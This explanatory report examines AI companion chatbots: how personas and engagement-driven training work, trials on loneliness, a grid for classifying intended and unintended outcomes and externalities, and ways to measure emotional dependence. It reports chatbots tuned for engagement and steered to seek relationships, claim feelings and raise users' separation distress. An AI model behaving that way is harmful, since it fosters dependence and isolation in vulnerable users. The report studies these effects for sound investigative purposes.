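# Classifying the outcomes of deployed chatbots: intended effects, unintended effects, externalities and emotional dependence on AI companions

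## What a companion chatbot is, and three kinds of outcome

An AI companion is a chatbot character that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell companionship as their main product. Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user a personal companion, and Character.AI hosts millions of characters that its users write for themselves and each other. Some people also treat a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a companion, though OpenAI designed it mainly for tasks like writing and looking things up.

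A deployment is the release of a chatbot to real users, together with its model, interface, pricing, rules and support. Its makers want some of its effects and not others, and some effects reach people who have never opened the app. Anyone who investigates a complaint or drafts a rule has to distinguish these kinds of effect, because the remedy for a harm depends on whether somebody chose it and who suffers it.

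The definition of a companion above depends on what the user does. In *All too human*, Shevlin instead classifies systems by purpose. He uses "Social AI" for conversational systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs, which excludes ChatGPT, and "indirect" social use for cases where people turn to a tutor or an assistant for company. This works well for sorting products but is awkward for sorting outcomes, because it sets aside the cases in which companionship arose without anyone planning it.

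### How companies build a companion character

Every character runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Replika combines its own models with other companies' models and adds scripted dialogue. Meta, which lets people create characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, started from its own Llama 3.1 model.

The persona is mostly written text. On Character.AI, an author can give a character a greeting, a short description, a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected 2.1 million English greetings and found that only 33% of the characters had a long description and 4% had a definition. For most characters, the model therefore generates nearly everything from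 a name, a short description and a greeting. On Replika, users buy personality traits with an in-app currency, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website.

When the user sends a message, software combines the operator's standing instructions, the character's instructions and the conversation so far into one text, and the model writes the next reply. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes Character.AI users who edit a character's reply by hand and find the next one closer to what they wanted. They call this training, but the model probably hasn't changed, and the next reply is closer because the edited one is now part of the text the model continues.

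A company can also train a persona into the model itself, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls character training. Developers change the model's weights, the numbers it learned from data, so that it keeps the same underlying manner whatever the prompt adds. There was still little public research on the practice in mid-2026, and outsiders know little about its side effects.

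A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless software stores it and supplies it again. Replika keeps some memories in a tab where the user can read, add and delete them, and draws others automatically from patterns in the conversation history. ChatGPT has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguishes "saved memories", which the user has asked for, from insights the system gathers from past chats. Shevlin judged ChatGPT poorly suited to a lasting relationship because it could retain so little of a long exchange, but this limitation has since become less severe.

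The remaining ingredient is further training on feedback. Replika asks users to vote messages up or down and to mark them as loved, funny, offensive or meaningless, but does not explain what happens to the votes. Meta's engineers have been more forthcoming. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a cycle that Meta ran through 15 versions of its model:

1. Meta releases a version, logs conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and draws a varied sample.
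2. Trained annotators read a conversation with two possible replies and pick the more engaging one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. It gives each reply $y$ in a context $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and engineers fit the scores so that

   $$P(\text{annotator prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

   where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
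4. Engineers train the chat model towards replies with high scores, then give it to a random group of users for a week and compare them with users of the current model.

Users' own behaviour plays a smaller part. Nie and colleagues tried several signals and kept two for choosing training examples: whether the user writes back within ten minutes, and whether the user gives a thumbs up. They judge success in the weekly tests by engagement "breadth", roughly the share of days on which people use the characters at all, and "depth", how much active users use them. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. In the eighth, depth fell by 2.9% after training had optimised for the reward model's scores beyond the point where they were reliable.

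A thumbs up at Meta therefore helps shape a model that every character shares, and each release changes all of them at once. Replika similarly warns users that a companion may seem different after an update, and advises them to keep chatting and reacting until it feels like itself again. An update can change the character a user knew even if the written persona and stored memories stay the same.

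### Why people bond with general assistants

Many people who end up with an AI companion did not set out to find one. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way friendships form at work. Someone asks an assistant for help with a tense email and vents about the colleague who will receive it. The reply is warm, and next time the person says a little more. The assistant is available at two in the morning, and the person can confide in it without risking embarrassment or burdening a friend.

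Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which researchers working with OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among participants assigned personal topics, the preference for taking personal problems to a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for taking them to an AI rose by 11.6%. These preferences hardly changed among participants who kept to impersonal topics. People do not always act on their stated preferences, but the shift occurred even though nobody had instructed the model to be comforting.

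People may bond even with a chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk once a week to a generic chatbot. By the third week, the participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. Since they were all existing users, the result may not apply to people new to AI companions.

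### How many people do this

The best figures for a whole population come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its survey of 2,028 people in the UK, sampled to match the census, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures matter more for questions about distress, because someone who tried it once will hardly notice if the service later stops.

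In November, Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In that study, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The 33% matches the earlier figure of a third, though the survey question was different. Character.AI alone had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024, according to a newspaper count that Lee and Joseph cite, and more than half were 24 or younger.

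Emotional support from chatbots looks rarer in usage logs than it is, because the logs count exchanges rather than people. Shi and colleagues put it at about 3% of exchanges on general assistants, while around a quarter of US users say they have turned to AI for it.

### Outcome, harm, intention, externality

An outcome is a change in someone's life that would not have happened without the deployment. A harm is an outcome that leaves a person worse off in some respect, even if they gain in others.

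Under the first definition, a correlation is not enough to count as an outcome. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, but its researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to use chatbots or chatbot use made them lonelier. Until that is settled, the extra loneliness cannot be classified as an outcome of chatbot use.

An intended outcome is an effect that the developer or operator aimed at, as an end or as a means to one. An unintended outcome is an effect that nobody responsible for the deployment aimed at, whether or not they foresaw it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton's classic 1936 paper on the subject called such consequences of purposive action "unanticipated". That word is narrower than "unintended", since people can anticipate an effect without aiming at it.

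An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither the provider nor the user. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. His *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) discussed costs that businesses impose on bystanders, such as damage to nearby woods from railway engine sparks, and proposed taxes to correct for them.

The categories "intended", "unintended" and "externality" overlap. Pigou's burnt woods were both unintended and an externality, so sorting effects into three separate categories would mean listing the woods twice or losing half of the information. The labels combine two separate questions: whether anyone responsible aimed at the effect, and whom it affects. Each question has two answers, so effects can be classified in a two-by-two grid.

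| | Falls on the user or the provider | Falls on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Someone responsible aimed at it | People use Meta's characters more often and for more | A companion urges its user to take a worry to a friend, because the operator wants the friendship to last |
| Nobody responsible aimed at it | A user recognises a neurodivergent condition while talking with ChatGPT | Friends see less of a user, as the operator expected but did not want |

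The top left cell needs little interpretation, since Nie and colleagues state engagement as their goal. The grid doesn't classify effects by whether they are welcome, so it doesn't show whether more engagement is good for the user.

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports an unintended benefit from interviews with 13 people who had AI companions. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent (had ADHD or autism), and two of those eight said that AI had helped them identify it. Thirteen interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that unintended effects can be beneficial.

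Here "externality" refers only to who is affected, so an operator can intend one, as in the top right cell. Many economists use the word only for side effects. The example in that cell is hypothetical, though Shi and colleagues propose prompts of this kind.

There is now experimental evidence for the bottom right cell. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most participants used AI chiefly for productivity, so this was hardly a study of companionship, and people who know they have given something up may deliberately fill the gap. Still, random assignment makes this much stronger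 evidence of cause than a survey. An operator who has read the result and changes nothing now foresees that some users will see less of their friends, so the friends' loss becomes a foreseen externality, though still not an intended one. The experiment also suggests that chatbots spare friends and colleagues some work, because participants asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

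### One user, one outage

A hypothetical user of a companion app has talked every evening for eight months with a character she wrote, and she has come to rely on the conversation to get to sleep. One night the servers fail. She does not know whether the character will come back or remember her. She lies awake, calls her sister at one in the morning and misses work the next day.

Something like this happens on a large scale. The UK AI Security Institute counted more than thirty times the usual hourly number of posts on Character.AI's Reddit forum during one outage. In the grid, her evenings of company belong at the top left if the operator intended them. Her bad night belongs at the bottom left, assuming nobody wanted it, and her sister's broken sleep belongs at the bottom right. A single failure therefore had effects in two cells, and the bond that made it painful may well belong in a third.

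Those placements are guesses until someone has done the work behind them. The steps go in this order, because nobody can sensibly ask whether an operator foresaw a harm before knowing what the harm was and what caused it:

1. Write down what the operator meant the companion to do for her, and test whether it did.
2. Measure her reliance on it, to tell attachment, which can be harmless, from emotional dependence, which is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to her judgment.
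3. Trace her distress to the outage, or to something else that happened that week.
4. Decide whether anyone intended the harm, foresaw it or did neither.
5. Find who bears the cost, including any part that she imposed on her own later self without reckoning with it, which economists call an internality.
6. Record the harm in a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories that lets other people compare it with similar cases.
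7. Choose a response, and check what it does to users who are already attached, since taking the character away to protect her could bring back the same bad night.

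## Writing down what the chatbot was meant to do and testing whether it does

Before judging the bad night in the outage example, an investigator should find out what the operator meant the companion to do for its user and whether it was doing the user any good. A harm may call for a different response if the companion also brings a real benefit.

### Finding the aims

Companies rarely publish a list of their aims, but these can be inferred from several sources, of which marketing is the easiest to find. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) quote an advertisement describing Replika as "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". They also interviewed Replika's chief executive and investors, who all said that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less lonely.

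Terms of service reveal less about what a chatbot was meant to do, because lawyers write them to limit liability and they mostly list what the company does not promise. A clause saying that an app is not a medical service is good evidence that the company does not intend to offer treatment. But if the company also advertises the app as a source of comfort, the advertisement is still evidence that it intends the app to comfort people.

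Training objectives and business metrics show what engineers work towards from week to week. At Meta, as described above, that is engagement. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a broader aim from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who thinks the average person has less company than they would like and sees chatbots as part of the answer. But neither of Meta's two engagement measures would show whether anyone had become less lonely.

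A company can have a stated aim, the benefit it describes to the public, and a commercial aim, whatever earns it money. Both may be sincere, and they may be compatible much of the time, but they conflict when a user no longer needs the product. Someone who makes new friends and cancels her subscription fulfils the stated aim but costs the company revenue. Gizmodo observed that if lonely people can become addicted to chatbots, companies have a financial incentive to keep them lonely.

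Users also have aims, which are harder to discover because people seldom state them. De Freitas and colleagues looked for them in 3,201 conversations from Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008. They trained a language model to identify messages expressing loneliness, checked its choices by hand and found such messages in 4.9% of the conversations. They think the true share of lonely users is almost certainly higher. In app store reviews, 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. People also want things other than company. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with the character, and the woman in the outage example wanted, among other things, to get to sleep.

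Some aims are only implied. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* describes an implicit promise that companions will relieve loneliness or train people for real relationships. Such a promise belongs on the list of aims, marked as implied, if the company benefits from users believing it.

### Turning an aim into a prediction

An aim such as "helps with loneliness" is too vague to test. It could mean that people feel less lonely at the end of a chat than at the start, or that they are less lonely next month than they would have been without the app. The evidence turns out to support the first much better than the second. A procedure that forces the investigator to choose between them looks like this:

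1. Collect the marketing, terms of service, training objectives and metrics that applied at the time of the complaint, since companies change all of them.
2. Write down each aim and whose it is: the company's stated aim, its commercial aim or the user's own.
3. Mark the aims that are only means to another. A company may want long conversations just because they sell subscriptions, but the long conversations are still intended.
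4. Rewrite each aim as a prediction that says who will change, in what respect, by when and compared with what.
5. Look for evidence that could prove the prediction wrong, and note any aim for which there is none.

The comparison in step 4 needs the most care. Loneliness rises and falls on its own, and people who fill in the same questionnaire repeatedly often report less of it over time. A fall in loneliness among users is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot helped, unless similar people without it are shown to have improved less.

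### Relief at the end of a chat

De Freitas and colleagues ran the best-known experiments with results that favour companions. They built a character, Jessie, on OpenAI's models and recruited people through online platforms for paid tasks. In one experiment, each person spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They answered three questions before and after, each on a 100-point scale, from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feeling left out or lacking companionship.

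Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), which researchers generally call small. Among people who did nothing, loneliness rose from 41.2 to 46.1.

Loneliness among the 37 YouTube viewers fell from 31.9 to 28.8, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). A significant drop in one group and a nearly significant drop in another do not establish that the groups differ. Similarly, the finding that a chatbot relieves loneliness "on par" with a person means only that groups of about fifty showed no obvious difference.

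In a later, larger experiment with 1,381 people, the researchers gave the same model three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with an unemotional assistant, and barely changed with a bot that would only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. The companion's users scored 71 out of 100 for feeling heard, compared with 25 for the assistant's users, and this difference explained more of the drop in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed. In a final experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had influenced people's answers. The companion's users still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than the restricted bot's users.

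The claim in Replika's advertisement that people feel heard thus holds up, at least for a chatbot of this kind. The claim that the character "genuinely cares" is about the software rather than its users, so no loneliness score could confirm it.

De Freitas and colleagues also had 314 people chat with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Over the week, the chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before the daily chat and 30.7 after it, and the latter was about 5.5 points below the control group's average. The researchers concluded that the companion reduced loneliness over the week.

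Their numbers also support a more modest interpretation. The control group, who never chatted, had average loneliness scores of 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The chatbot users' average just before chatting, 36.6, was no better than that. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, and the gap between them did not widen over time. Each chat seems to have brought relief that was gone by the next day's session. The marketing researcher Erik Hermann, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, praised the work as rigorous evidence that companions deliver "momentary relief from loneliness", and "momentary" seems to describe these results accurately.

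### What happens over weeks and months

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether such moments have a cumulative effect. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow student they had been randomly paired with, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Sam ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and was instructed to listen actively, validate feelings and behave like a supportive friend. The students completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the trial and on day 15, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

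404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported that texting another student reduced loneliness by about 9%, while the chatbot and journaling each reduced it by about 2%. Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so the short-term lift that De Freitas and colleagues measured probably occurred, but it did not lead to less loneliness two weeks later.

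Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth cannot explain the result. But the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

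Three things weaken the comparison between Sam and a human partner. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have given them a head start. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, as Jessie did in the week-long experiment. Only a lack of memory, and perhaps the students' low starting loneliness, would help to explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence diary.

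Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran a similar trial of Replika itself. They assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or on social health, a broader measure of belonging and satisfaction with other people. But with about ninety people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and the relief De Freitas and colleagues measured straight after a chat was smaller than that.

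Everyone in the four-week ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier, run by MIT and OpenAI, used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Instead, it compared kinds of use. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how expressive its voice was and what they talked about. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) detected no significant effects of these assigned conditions on loneliness, although another abstract of the same trial reports slightly more loneliness among people given personal topics.

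People who used it more each day were also lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how long to chat, so this result, like the Gallup survey, does not establish cause, though journalists often cite it as evidence of harm.

In the largest experiment, personal conversations with AI made people lonelier, the opposite of what the companies promised. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) studied 12,365 French adults. Half were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, and the others went on as usual. The conversations also lowered life satisfaction, increased depressive feelings and led people to eat more dinners alone.

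Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues set out competing predictions in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Talking to an AI might help people work through their worries or encourage them to dwell on them. It might give people the confidence to see others more, or it might replace time with others. The extra dinners people ate alone suggest some of this replacement occurred, and they are harder to dismiss than answers about feelings because people only have to count them. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they cannot tell what in them caused the harm.

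A trial this large can detect very small changes. According to the plan, 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person past only about 2% of the population. The result is therefore strong evidence about the direction of the effect, but statistical significance alone does not show that the effect is large.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people for longer but did not assign them to experimental conditions. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people took part, 979 of them completed all four surveys, and between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially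 at any given point.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, disconnected people tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not predict further disconnection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory, and something else in a person's life could drive both loneliness and chatbot use.

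### Why the results differ

| Participants | Length | Compared with | Loneliness among chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 15 minutes | Doing nothing, YouTube, another person | Fell |
| Online workers | 7 days | Reporting loneliness only | Lower straight after each chat |
| 296 new students | 2 weeks | A daily sentence in a journal, or texting a peer | Fell no more than with the journal |
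| 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| 981 ChatGPT participants | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Rose |
| 2,149 adults | 12 months | No assigned comparison | Rose slightly after use increased |

Differences in when the studies measured loneliness explain much of their disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured it minutes after a chat, and the others measured it after weeks or months. A conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. Dunn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that feeling good in the moment is "the easy thing to test".

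A short experiment also leaves out one of the main ways a chatbot could do harm, which is by replacing time with other people. De Freitas and colleagues told people in the 15-minute experiment not to do anything else social during the session, so the chatbot could not replace time with friends. Over the 28 days of ordinary life in France, people were free to skip a phone call or a dinner because they had already talked to the chatbot.

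The choice of control group matters just as much. Jessie compared well with 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier. Sam compared poorly with a fellow student and was no better than a diary, which is free and takes a minute. Each comparison is valid but tests something different. Claiming that a companion can replace human company requires much more evidence than claiming that it is better than an evening with nothing to do.

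The French participants also chose their own AI tool, and many may have picked a general assistant. A companion company could object that its own product is warmer and would do more, and the gap between Jessie's 8.7-point effect and the plain assistant's 2.1 gives this some support. But Li and colleagues designed Sam to be an ideal friend, Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika itself, and neither team found lasting relief. A UK trial that varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a bond found no lasting gain in wellbeing either. Because participants chose their own tools, the French result is a more realistic guide to what happens when people simply take up the habit.

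The hardest difference to settle is who took part. Most of these people had not sought out a companion. Someone told to discuss her feelings with a chatbot every day may find it a chore or start brooding, while someone who chose to use one might get more from it. Dunn and her colleagues think companions could still help more isolated people, such as some of the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but this is weak evidence because there was no comparison group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a more encouraging six-week study, in which college students given a companion designed for wellness improved in wellbeing compared with students who did not get it.

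Research on people who already use companions is less favourable. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users who have few social contacts and turn to a companion for emotional support. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less human contact and, through that, to lower wellbeing. These are the right people to study, but they chose how much to use a companion, so cause and effect are again hard to separate.

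Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by taking ChatGPT away from randomly chosen people. Loneliness fell, and the effect was still there two weeks after people could use AI again (β = −0.16). It was larger among people who had had accounts for longer. Mood and general wellbeing did not change. However, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out anyone deeply attached to a character. None of these trials randomly gave or withheld a companion among people already attached to it, the users whose distress investigators most often have to classify.

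For now, an investigator can reasonably record that a well-designed companion briefly relieves loneliness, that nobody has shown it to reduce loneliness over months, and that daily personal chats may slightly increase loneliness. The entry for an individual user may differ. No trial above measured whether an evening chat helps someone fall asleep, so the best evidence about the woman in the example would be how she slept before she had the app and on nights she did not open it.

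### Why engagement and enjoyment are poor measures of benefit

Operators have plenty of data on how long people chat and how much they like it, but they often mistake these for proof that the chatbot is good for people. In the French trial, participants rated their AI conversations as pleasant, more so on average than the control group did. A company that had collected only those ratings would have reported a success and missed that the participants had become lonelier.

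Time spent is also an unreliable measure of benefit. In the Cleverbot data, conversations in which someone expressed loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the rest, and had twice as many turns. If an app made its users lonelier, its engagement might well rise. Even users' willingness to pay is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Fréget and colleagues noted in their plan that people might demand more money to give up AI even if it had done nothing for their wellbeing.

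Engagement has some value as evidence. De Freitas and colleagues found that people who sent more messages got slightly more relief from each session, though the link was weak. But an investigator should measure the effect that was promised. If the aim is entertainment, as it must be for many people who write stories with a character, the investigator should measure enjoyment.

### Benefits beyond loneliness

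The implied promise that chatbots can prepare people for real relationships has some experimental support, at least for a narrow task. Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Since both groups used a chatbot, the difference seems to come from the preparation rather than from chatbot use alone.

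The only evidence for other benefits is what users say. Of the Replika reviews that mention loneliness, 89% are positive, compared with 64% of the others. This shows that some lonely people value the app, but people who tried it and felt worse may have deleted it without writing a review. De Freitas and colleagues also warn that lonely people may just give higher ratings.

The most serious claim of this kind comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), in which Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. About thirty of them (3%) said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Unless Replika's makers set out to prevent suicide, this would be an unintended benefit, and a far more important one than a small improvement on a loneliness scale.

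The survey is weak evidence of causation. It included only current users, so it missed people who had left, including any whom the app had made worse. It also had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without intervention. De Freitas and colleagues raise the same selection problem about the survey's finding that these students were lonelier than average but felt well supported by Replika.

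The trials do not refute the claim either. They measured loneliness and wellbeing in a few hundred or a few thousand people, few of whom were likely to be in crisis, and an average can stay flat even when a handful of people benefit greatly. The students' accounts are good evidence that some users believe a companion helped keep them alive. An investigator should record this as a reported benefit of unknown frequency and ask any user who reports it what they would do if the app stopped working.

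## Measuring emotional dependence

After learning what a companion did for its user, an investigator finds out how the user relied on it. Reliance counts as emotional dependence only if it is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's judgment. Heavy use is not enough, and neither is attachment, an emotional bond with the chatbot. A novelist who writes with a character for four hours a day is not dependent if she drops it without regret when the book is finished. A widower who chats for ten minutes a day and feels real affection for the character is not dependent either if he sees his friends as often as before.

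Time spent with a chatbot is easy to measure and somewhat informative. The heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial tended to do worst, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. But in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why a limit on hours or messages would be a poor threshold for dependence. When people use AI to make decisions, researchers can clearly identify overreliance when a person accepts a wrong answer. Comfort has no wrong answer, so somebody would have to decide how much of it is too much. Nguyen and colleagues instead look for the qualities in the definition above, such as a user finding it hard to stop or letting the chatbot settle important questions.

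People who think they are dependent often describe what they have given up. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe a Reddit user, probably a teenager, whose almost daily chatbot use cut into sleep, schoolwork and time with other people. Others describe failed attempts to stop. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two Reddit forums about the harms of AI, one of them for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The most common theme was trouble with self-regulation, including relapse and recovery, at about 39% of the posts they classified. People join such forums to discuss this problem, so the figure can't be generalized to all chatbot users.

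### How a bond can become dependence

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between small children and their caregivers. The bond has four signs: a child stays close to a parent (proximity maintenance), protests when the parent leaves (separation distress), runs to the parent when frightened (safe haven) and feels safe enough to explore because the parent is there (secure base).

Julian De Freitas, who ran the loneliness experiments described earlier, argues that users of AI companions show all four. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his evidence. In one small study, Replika users routinely used the app at lunch or before bed. In another, they rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas users of a general assistant ranked it below the people they knew.

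The fourth sign helps distinguish attachment from dependence, because a secure bond should make someone more able to manage alone. If a user has become more confident with other people since she began talking to a character, the bond may be helping her. De Freitas contrasts such a bond with dysfunctional attachment, which brings anxiety and can arise when the companion responds inconsistently.

Companions can also appear to need care. A Reddit user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot was not real. Such guilt could keep someone in a relationship that no longer comforts them.

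How well the theory fits is still debatable. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, accept that it describes how people seek comfort and feel distress at separation, but point out that it assumes a conscious human partner. Many of the 52 emotionally involved users they interviewed felt that the AI was alive or sincere while knowing it was a program, a tension that a theory about parents and children does not address.

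Research on addiction offers a different account of how dependence forms. Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A smoker may crave every cigarette but enjoy few of them. If the same thing happened with chatbots, people would grow more reluctant to give one up while enjoying it less.

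### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in two trials with 3,532 UK adults. They needed a chatbot whose relationship-seeking they could raise or lower by degrees. Relationship-seeking here means behaviour that builds a bond, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, self-disclosure and showing investment in the user.

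A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a further list of numbers that they could add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. They started with thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a businesslike reply to the same message. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the businesslike one more likely. If $h$ stands for the activations and $v$ for the vector, the model continues its work from

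$$h + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them through conversation. When simulated users asked for less warmth, the scores of instructed models fell by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while those of strongly steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point.

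In the main trial, 2,026 people chatted with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people used it in a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later. Within each trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the dose, the subject (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to a trial, so comparisons between a month of chats and a single session are weaker evidence.

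Most of their results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones. These comparisons measure the difference between a warm chatbot and a deliberately cold one, which may be larger than the difference between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one.

### Liking fell while wanting rose

Over the month, people rated the warm versions an average of 7.4 points more likeable and 5.4 points more engaging than the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100. Much of this advantage wore off. The gap in engagement fell from 11 points after the first chat to 4 after the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They found both about equally helpful throughout.

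Wanting increased over the same weeks that people came to feel less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which Kirk and colleagues used to measure separation distress. This distress was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster at higher doses.

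The researchers also wanted a measure that did not rely on self-reports. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time without extra pay. 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session trial. They had also reported more separation distress than those who finished at once (65.6 points against 35.9).

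Goodbyes are hard to interpret. On average, people were about as likely to say goodbye to the cold versions as to the warm ones, and many said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues suspect they were curious how such a formal machine would respond. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

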